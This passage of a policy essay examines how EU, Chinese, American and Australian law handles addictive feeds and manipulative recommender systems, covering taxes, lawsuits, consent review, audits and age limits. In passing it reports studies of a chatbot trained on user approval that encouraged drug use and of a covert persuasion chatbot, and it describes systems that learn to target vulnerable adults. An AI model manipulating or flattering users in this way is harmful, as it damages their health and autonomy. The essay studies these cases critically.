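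The proposed remedy needs testing too. Without viewing time, other signals would count for more, including replies, which can be a worse guide to what users value. Milli and colleagues also showed that a feed built on explicit preferences can get better for its user without becoming less hostile to anyone else.

### Are the legal grounds firm enough?

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a final decision in any of these three cases. A separate inquiry into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was still open in July. The Commission has continued to issue preliminary findings on other subjects. The most recent, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), concerns scam advertisements.

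The Commission's final decision against X, which brought a fine of €120 million, came about 17 months after the preliminary findings, Morgan notes. The same interval would put decisions on the three behavioural cases in July 2027, December 2027 and April 2028, but one case is a poor basis for a forecast. The X decision also concerned simpler matters, such as misleading verification badges. If the Commission confirms a breach, the fine can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*. A case can also end in binding commitments, as one about TikTok's advertising records did in December 2025.

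Morgan doubts that a court would uphold the findings. Public authorities may punish only breaches of rules that were clear and foreseeable, and the Act doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. The Commission could have published guidelines on these risks under Article 35(3) but hasn't. Morgan sees the findings as the start of a negotiation over redesign, though he considers action against these features overdue.

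This objection is more persuasive against the remedies than against the findings on risk assessment. The Act expressly requires platforms to consider mental well-being and the design of their recommenders, and its preamble mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addiction. A company could foresee that it had to examine night-time use by children, but it was harder to foresee that an adult's feed must stop scrolling. Companies had more warning about minors, because Article 28 requires all platforms accessible to minors to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. Lievens and colleagues point out that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on that article already recommend turning autoplay off by default and keeping endless scrolling away from children.

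"Well-being" is also undefined. Baranowska and Malgieri, in *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), suggest a two-part test. A regulator would first show that a design captures too much attention, measured by time and exposure to intense content, and then that it affects autonomy, health or social participation. The regulator would not need a clinical diagnosis of addiction, since a design can predictably weaken people's control over their time even if few become ill. Experiments on self-control already measure something close to this loss of control, but they still can't show how many lost minutes amount to "serious" harm under Article 34.

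### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The Digital Services Act requires companies to manage risks. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain practices altogether, for companies of any size. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and a breach can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish each of the following:

1. Someone marketed, put into service or used an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
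2. The techniques had the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They caused someone to take a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.
4. This caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to cause it, to that person, another person or a group.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban, too, applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative technique.

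The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 explain how it reads these words, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. The guidelines require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its significance depends on factors such as its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the affected people are. The ban can also cover a system that learned during training to manipulate people, even if nobody intended it to.

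A company would have difficulty defending a product like the chatbot Williams and colleagues simulated, which was trained on user approval and encouraged drug use in the few users open to it. The encouragement is manipulative, it leads to a decision, and the harm is serious and easy to identify.

Owen's year of angry videos is a much harder case. Nothing in the feed was subliminal, because he saw every clip. A regulator might argue that the system had learned a manipulative technique, but would have to identify the decision it distorted. Owen made thousands of small decisions to keep watching, and no single one did him noticeable harm. By the end of the year he preferred the videos to his novels, so each choice matched what he wanted at the time. To call his decisions distorted, the regulator would have to judge them by his earlier preferences, and Article 5 contains no instruction to do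 that.

The preamble recognises that harms may accumulate over time, so a harm isn't excluded just for being slow, but it is hard to show that the accumulated harm is significant. Scaled up to a year, Allcott and colleagues' estimate of the overuse caused by self-control problems is 292 hours per person. That sounds significant, but their model values the loss at only about $80 a year. A change in taste is even harder to value.

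Secrecy alone doesn't trigger the ban either. A commercial version of Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot would easily satisfy the first condition, but a new opinion about basic income isn't a harm. Because the ban depends on the result, it doesn't help people who object to the method itself.

### What the critics asked for

The Commission's 2021 draft was narrower. It covered subliminal techniques used to distort behaviour, and only where they caused physical or psychological harm. Franklin, Ashton and two colleagues criticised it on three main points in a second 2022 paper, *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*.

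First, they argued that manipulation includes changing people's preferences, and that this doesn't require hidden images or sounds. The final text partly addresses this. It adds manipulative and deceptive techniques, which people may notice, and it applies whether distorting behaviour is the aim or only the effect. It still doesn't mention preference change, so a regulator can act on such a change only through a decision that results from it.

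The second criticism was that the draft protected only people who were vulnerable because of age or disability, although a system can also infer and exploit measurable differences in personality and other mental traits. The final text adds only people in a "specific social or economic situation". A chatbot that singles out impulsive adults would therefore fall outside Article 5(1)(b) unless their impulsiveness came with one of the listed conditions. It could still fall under Article 5(1)(a) if its technique was manipulative.

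Third, the paper proposed that lawmakers recognise harm to people's time and to their right to an unmanipulated opinion. The final text's term "significant harm" is broader than the draft's wording and could include lost time in an extreme case. Autonomy appears in the final text only as part of the test for distortion, so a person who loses autonomy without harm to their health or finances probably has no claim under Article 5.

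There is still a good case for keeping the ban narrow. Lawmakers can't easily attach a fine of 7% of turnover to something as common as preference change. A ban on systems that change tastes would cover Ruth's jazz, language courses and apps that help people stop gambling. The Act's preamble accordingly leaves room for lawful medical treatment and ordinary advertising. A vague ban would also discourage small companies most, because they can't afford to litigate its meaning. The best evidence of systems exploiting preference change still comes from simulations in which researchers decided how users would respond.

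A narrow ban misses small harms to very many people. Articles 34 and 35 are better suited to these harms because they require a company to reduce a risk without anyone having to prove that a particular user was manipulated. But they apply only to very large services, and Baranowska and Malgieri note that smaller services such as dating apps use the same attention-capturing designs. EU consumer law covers some of their unfair practices, and the Commission is preparing new proposals.

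### China's rules and American state laws

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022, address addiction more directly than either EU law. Article 8 requires providers to regularly review their algorithms and the algorithms' effects, and forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Article 12 encourages providers to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar content, as TikTok's dispersion is supposed to do. Article 17 requires providers to let users switch off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the tags that describe them. This is broader than Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, which doesn't give users control over tags.

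Article 18 forbids using algorithms to draw minors into internet addiction. Article 20 protects workers whose orders, pay and hours depend on an algorithm, such as couriers. It is one of the few provisions aimed at people outside the feed's audience, since couriers don't appear in the figures for a food app's customers.

The fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for many breaches, although authorities can suspend a service's updates. The rules serve the state's aims as well as users' interests, since providers must promote "mainstream values", so compliance is not evidence that a feed reflects what its users want. The celebrity sleep campaign began about two months after the rules took effect, and an Article 8 review should detect results like its increase in late-night use.

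American states have concentrated on children. California and New York both passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds", which roughly means feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user or their device. A platform may not show such a feed to a minor without a parent's consent. Neither state has to prove that the feed harmed the child. This makes the laws simple to apply, but they treat a teenager's personalised jazz videos the same as personalised dieting videos, and they don't protect adults.

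The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Companies argue that ranking posts is a form of expression, like a newspaper editor's choice of stories. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court gave some protection to platforms that apply their own content standards, but left open whether that protection extends to feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, also challenged California's law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand while the case continued, including the restriction on feeds, but blocked a rule that hid the number of likes from minors by default. The court said that whether an algorithm is expressive depends on facts about each platform, so individual companies can still challenge the law.

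From 1 January 2027, California's statute requires platforms to take reasonable steps to determine who is a minor. Until then, its restriction applies only where a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. New York's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and that state's restriction takes effect 180 days after the final rules are issued.

| Law | Whose harm counts | What a regulator must prove |
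|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Users and minors; non-users and the public where the risk fits one of the four categories | A very large service assessed a systemic risk inadequately, or took measures that were not reasonable, proportionate and effective |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Users, without any test of harm | A very large service's recommender has no option free of profiling |
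| Digital Services Act, Article 28 | Minors | A platform open to minors lacks appropriate measures for their privacy, safety and security |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Users, minors, non-users and groups | A prohibited technique, distorted behaviour, a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, and actual or likely significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation, and others harmed as a result | Exploitation of the vulnerability, distorted behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm |
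| China's 2022 provisions | Users, minors, older people, platform workers and the public | Breach of a listed duty, such as the ban on models that lead users into addiction |
| California and New York laws on addictive feeds | Minors | A covered platform gave a minor a personalised feed without a parent's consent, subject to each law's rules on knowing the user's age |

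## Choosing among taxes, liability, consent rules and audits

Existing laws mostly tell companies what to do or avoid, and a company that complies pays nothing for the harm that remains. Economists, lawyers and campaigners have proposed other instruments: taxes, lawsuits, consent rules, audits, and limits that apply to a whole group. Each depends on a measurement, such as the harm from one more car or the cause of one teenager's depression. If nobody can make that measurement, the instrument may have no effect or push companies in the wrong direction.

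### What a corrective tax has to equal

A corrective tax should equal the harm that one more unit of an activity does to other people, less any benefit it brings them. In the earlier traffic example, 1,000 drivers choose between a highway and a side street. Suppose each car on the side street harms the residents as much as an 8-minute delay harms a driver. The best number of cars to divert is then 350.

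A charge worth 8 minutes for using the street is too high because it ignores the drivers left on the highway. With 650 cars there, each car delays the others by 6.5 minutes in total, so a driver who leaves saves them that time. The charge should therefore be worth 8 − 6.5 = 1.5 minutes. Taking the street is then equivalent to a trip of 15 + 1.5 = 16.5 minutes, the same as the highway, and 350 drivers take it.

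A badly set tax can do more damage than the problem it was meant to solve. If the council charged the full 8 minutes, taking the street would be equivalent to a 23-minute trip, so everyone would stay on the highway, which takes 20. The morning's total, including the harm to residents, would be 20,000 minutes, compared with 19,000 with no charge and 18,775 with the right one. These totals exclude the charge itself because the council receives the money.

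A council could estimate the right charge from traffic counts, journey times and a survey of residents. The harm from social media is much harder to observe, so most proposals would tax something else. In 2019 the economist Paul Romer proposed a tax on revenue from targeted advertising, with higher rates for larger companies. Maryland adopted a tax of 2.5 to 10% on digital advertising revenue in 2021, and in 2024 Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson called for a 50% tax on such revenue above $500 million a year. Bursztyn and colleagues think their finding of a product market trap strengthens the case for taxing social media.

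Critics object that platforms pass such taxes on to advertisers. Google, for instance, added a 2% fee to advertisements shown in Britain after the government introduced a 2% tax on digital services in 2020. A more basic problem is that a tax on revenue may not change the feed. Suppose ranking policy A earns $10 per user a month, while policy B does less harm and earns $9. After a 50% tax they earn $5 and $4.50, so the company still chooses A. The tax could change that choice only if the company had another reason to prefer B, worth between 50 cents and a dollar per user a month. The tax could also make subscriptions more attractive than advertising, which was part of Romer's aim.

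Taxing time spent on an app seems to target the harm more closely. Suppose a survey finds that an app harms other people by $60 per user a month, and that the average user spends 30 hours a month on it. The average harm is $2 an hour, but the harm from one more hour may differ. If classmates feel left out because a student uses the app at all, her thirtieth hour may do them almost no extra harm.

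The $2 rate also works poorly for judging a change of ranking policy. Suppose a new policy reduces the harm to $45, but people enjoy the calmer feed and stay for 33 hours. The company's tax bill rises from $60 to $66 per user even though the app does less harm. A tax that rewarded the reduction in harm would have to fall by $15. Estimating that figure would require comparing the two policies, with whole groups of people assigned to each. The prices that students put on TikTok and Instagram can't provide it because they compare each app with its absence.

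### Proving what caused one person's illness

Unlike a tax, a lawsuit doesn't require a rate set in advance, because a jury decides what a company owes after the harm has happened. But the plaintiff has to prove what caused the harm.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

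A "substantial factor" in California law is one that contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way, even if it wasn't the only cause. Kaley's lawyers therefore didn't have to show that she would have been healthy without Instagram and YouTube. They concentrated on design features such as autoplay, partly because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields companies from liability for what other people post. This emphasis may limit what lawsuits can change, because a complaint about ranking is harder to separate from a complaint about the posts. A company can respond by removing autoplay while keeping a ranking policy that changes users' tastes.

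The judge refused a new trial in early June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July, with their arguments to follow. ABC News notes that the verdict could influence thousands of similar cases. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) welcomed both this verdict and one reached in New Mexico a day earlier.

Later cases have produced settlements but little evidence about causation. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to end a trial and settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In late October, Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test* (2026) described another case as only the second with individual plaintiffs to go to trial. Meta settled with the teenage plaintiff within days, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles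 With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A settlement may reflect a company's fear of a jury verdict or the cost of continuing the case, so neither sum is an estimate of the harm.

Statistics that would persuade a regulator may not be enough for a plaintiff. Suppose that 80 of every 1,000 heavy users would become depressed with autoplay off, and 100 do with it on. Autoplay then causes 20 of the 100 cases. If nothing distinguishes those 20 people from the rest, each plaintiff has a one in five chance of being among them. Civil plaintiffs normally have to show that their claim is more likely true than not, so their lawyers need evidence about the individual, such as a record of nights spent on the app before the illness began. A jury that relied on the averages would compensate either all 100 people or none, but a regulator could charge the company for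 20 cases without knowing whose they were.

Non-users can seldom sue. A negligence claim requires that the company owed the plaintiff a duty of care, and courts are reluctant to extend that duty to strangers harmed by a user's own decision. A woman whose brother never apologises, because a chatbot told him he was right, has probably suffered nothing that a court would compensate, and she may not know about the conversation. Residents of a side street have a clearer complaint, but every driver who passes is entitled to use the road, and each resident's loss is small compared with legal fees. Public authorities can combine small losses into one large claim, as the 47 states did for teenage users. This is probably the most practical route for non-users too, but the authority would still have to measure how much of the traffic or ill feeling the product had caused.

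### Consent before an experiment

Franklin and colleagues would intervene earlier, when companies experiment on users to learn how to change their behaviour. In *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a guest post on the OECD's site, they propose regulating any experiment that materially alters a person's behaviour without informed consent. Companies would have to meet the standards of medical research, including review by an ethics board. The proposal is based on the Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, and on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

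One objection is that every routine product test would need review. A company that compares two colours for a button does so because it expects one of them to get more clicks. Which tests need review therefore depends almost entirely on what "materially" means.

Review may cost less than it sounds. If a platform runs 10,000 tests a year and a panel of five people spends an hour on each, the work takes 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time jobs, which a very large company could afford. Delay would be a greater burden, since a team that now launches a test the same afternoon might wait weeks. A company with 20 employees could not manage the staffing or the delay.

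A consent rule limited to experiments would also let a company change the feed for all its users without asking anyone, but require consent to change it for half of them and measure the result. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls the intuition behind this the "A/B illusion", because the untested change exposes more people and the company learns less from it. The natural fix is to require review for launches as well as tests whenever the expected effect is serious.

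Asking for consent can also bias the measurement. People who most dislike being influenced will refuse to take part, so the results will exclude them, and those who agree may behave differently because they know what the researchers are looking for. Velez and colleagues could not have tested covert persuasion on people who knew which opinion the chatbot would argue against. University ethics boards already allow some concealment in such studies if the researchers explain it afterwards. Platforms could do the same, and ask users at sign-up whether they accept experiments at all.

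A sensible rule would exempt minor tests and send a test to the board if it involves children, targets mood, sleep or political views, or withholds a known protection. The last condition would have covered TikTok's decision not to give a control group the changes meant to limit repeated exposure. But a board would probably have approved the Chinese sleep campaign, since friendly reminders to go to bed look harmless, and late-night use rose by almost 15% during it. A rule to stop any test that raises late-night use by more than 5% would have caught the increase without anyone having to predict it.

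User consent doesn't give non-users a say. A navigation company can't ask every resident along a new route for consent, and users can't give it on the residents' behalf. A review board could consider the residents' interests if its rules require the company to list who besides its users a test might affect.

### Sludge audits, and putting a value on time

Sludge audits need the least data of all these instruments. An auditor can count the steps and seconds it takes to switch a personalised feed on and to switch it off. If switching it off takes 40 seconds longer than switching it on, and two million people do it each year, they lose about 22,000 hours in total. The company's records would also show how many people started and gave up. Franklin and colleagues point to an American executive order of 2021 that aimed to reduce such "time taxes" in dealings with the government.

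The proposal goes beyond counting steps and would have audits identify mechanisms that change behaviour and preferences in ways that fit the criteria for sludge. An audit that only counted steps would pass an autoplaying feed. Detecting a change in preferences would take experiments, repeated surveys and a baseline, so the audit would no longer be cheap. Regulators could still require the simple audit everywhere and reserve the full one for products that other evidence has already made suspect. They should recount the steps without warning, since a company could cut nine screens to three and then move the first to a place where users won't find it.

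The same guest post asks the law to recognise harm to a person's time and autonomy. Time is easier to measure, but only the minutes people would have preferred to spend otherwise count as a loss. Allcott and colleagues' experiment with voluntary limits shows one way to estimate this. Autonomy has no comparable unit, so a court would have little basis for setting damages for its loss. Rules about methods, such as a ban on hidden persuasion, are a more practical way to protect autonomy because a regulator can check for a hidden instruction without estimating how much it influenced anyone.

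### The Digital Fairness Act's off switch

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The proposal covers addictive design and unfair personalisation, among much else (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026).

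Article 17 would require companies to let users turn off features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that this duty covers features designed to encourage compulsive use and those the company could reasonably foresee would encourage it. A regulator could therefore rely on the company's own test results without proving what its designers intended.

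As Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the draft also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". That would help in Owen's case, where a regulator using the AI Act would struggle to identify which decision a year of angry videos had distorted. Under the draft, each decision to keep watching could count, but the regulator would still have to show that the company had distorted it.

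In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that giving users an off switch for addictive design features leaves them with too much of the work. She is a policy adviser at EDRi, which has campaigned for stronger rules. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. These respondents chose to take part and already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence about users in general. Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a repeat of cookie banners, where inconvenient choices turned people against the rules.

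Whether autoplay and endless scrolling start on or off could matter more than whether users can switch them off. Suppose that turning them off cuts a person's use by 16%, the effect of the voluntary limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. If the features start on and 5% of users find and use the switch, average use falls by 0.8%. If they start off and 60% of users leave them off, it falls by 9.6%. The 5% and 60% are invented, but a platform could measure the real shares in a month by randomly assigning users to each default. Lawmakers could ask for that test before choosing a default. Article 29 of the draft would at least make it risky to hide the switch, because it bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new rules.

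The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, opposes the whole category. Patrick Grady, its head of European tech, says in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause it. He adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might cover books and television. The objection is a good reason to avoid the word "addiction" when reporting results, but it is a weaker argument against the off switch. Novels already have the equivalent of one, because the next chapter doesn't start by itself. The switch is also useful to anyone who watches more than they mean to, whether or not a doctor could diagnose them.

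The draft is more cautious on personalisation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that the draft would ban profile-based advertising when the trader is reasonably certain of dealing with a minor, or when the advertising relies on sensitive data such as health records. Personalised prices would be illegal if they were likely to harm someone the trader knew to be a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to check. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising leaves it out. A system that has learned to target lonely adults without recording that they are lonely might therefore escape these bans, though a separate, general ban on manipulative interfaces could still apply.

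The Commission estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. The estimate covers everything from subscription traps to fake countdowns, so it doesn't show how much harm the off switch alone would prevent. Companies could be fined up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, links these fines to a separate reform of enforcement.

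### Steering power as a reason to investigate

Competition authorities could use performative power, the largest average change a firm could cause by changing its algorithm, to decide which firms to examine. An authority might set a threshold, such as the ability to redirect 20% of a typical shop's visitors by changing a page's layout. In the example from the Google experiment, the figure was about 30%. A firm above the threshold would have to keep a dated log of ranking changes and share the results of its own tests with the authority.

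Because experiments give only a lower bound on this power, a result of 30% is enough to start an investigation, but a result of 5% doesn't clear a firm. The trigger for an investigation also has to specify which people and which outcome it covers, because a firm might have great power over which shops people visit and very little over what they believe.

Breaking up a powerful firm wouldn't necessarily reduce the harm. Two rival apps may compete by holding attention longer, and if students stay because their friends do, a second app gives them another place where they can be left out. Bursztyn and colleagues think the case for intervention is strongest for features that make life worse for people without an account. An authority could test for such features by requiring a platform to show full discussions to a random half of visitors without accounts, then comparing how many in each half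 sign up and how they rate the visit. If hiding the discussions raises sign-ups only by frustrating people, that would be evidence of harm to non-users, which a survey of the platform's customers would miss.

### Age limits and shared breaks

A student who quits social media alone loses touch with her friends, so she needs them to leave too. An off switch or better information doesn't solve this problem. Legal age limits are meant to make students leave together, and Bursztyn and colleagues also discuss voluntary coordination. For example, a school could collect pledges that take effect only if 80% of a year group sign. The school would learn how many students want a break, and nobody would risk leaving alone.

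Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) summarises the first results of a long-term study, which the eSafety Commissioner published in July.

| Share of under-16s | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
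| Using a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The fall in accounts was clearest on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). But the second row matters more for the trap, because a child who gives up social media when 81.5% of others still use it is in almost the same position as before. Most children who had accounts before the ban had either kept them or opened new ones by March, which the regulator blames on weak age checks.

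A smaller study in the *British Medical Journal* followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms after three months. About two thirds had met an age check, often one that only asked their age. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that 15 to 19% had used a fake account and 9 to 29% had used someone else's. Daily use was stable at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The ban may have had a larger effect at 14 and 15 than the slight fall suggests if use would otherwise have risen at those ages too, but the age groups were too small to confirm this.

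Neither study isolates the law's effect. Australian schools break up for the summer in December and are back by March, so children's use might have changed without any law. There is also little evidence yet of where the displaced time went. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, notes that use of AI chatbots did not clearly change and that nearly 22% of children are on Pinterest. The government compares the limit to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is partly fair, since people expect some teenagers to evade such a law. However, a drinking age can protect one child at a time, whereas leaving social media becomes easier for a child only after the limit has removed most of their friends from it.

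Three months is too short to judge the policy, particularly while the regulator is still investigating five platforms and the government plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million. But the results show that counting closed accounts would overstate its success. This should be useful to other governments, including the EU's, which plans to ban under-13s from social media (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). They could introduce a limit region by region, in random order, and ask children in each region how many of their friends have quit and whether they feel excluded.

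### Matching the instrument to the harm

| Instrument | Harm it suits best | What somebody must measure | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective tax | Physical harm to non-users, such as traffic | Harm from one more unit, less any benefit to others | The rate is wrong, or the tax falls on revenue or time and leaves the ranking policy alone |
| Liability | Serious injury to an identifiable user | What caused one person's injury | Small or scattered harms never reach a court |
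| Consent and ethics review | Risky tests and methods that users would reject | The likely effect before the test starts | Routine tests overwhelm the board, and harmless-looking ones get through |
| Sludge audit | Lost time and obstructed choices | Steps, seconds and the number of people who give up | An effortless feed passes |
| Off switch | Overuse that the user wants to reduce | How many people use the switch, and how far their use falls | Few people find it, and harm to others continues |
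| Performative power as a trigger | A firm's influence over users or businesses | A lower bound on the effect of changing the algorithm | A low estimate appears to clear a powerful firm |
| Age limit or shared break | Fear of being left out | How many of a person's friends really leave, and what they do instead | Too few leave, or they all move to another app |
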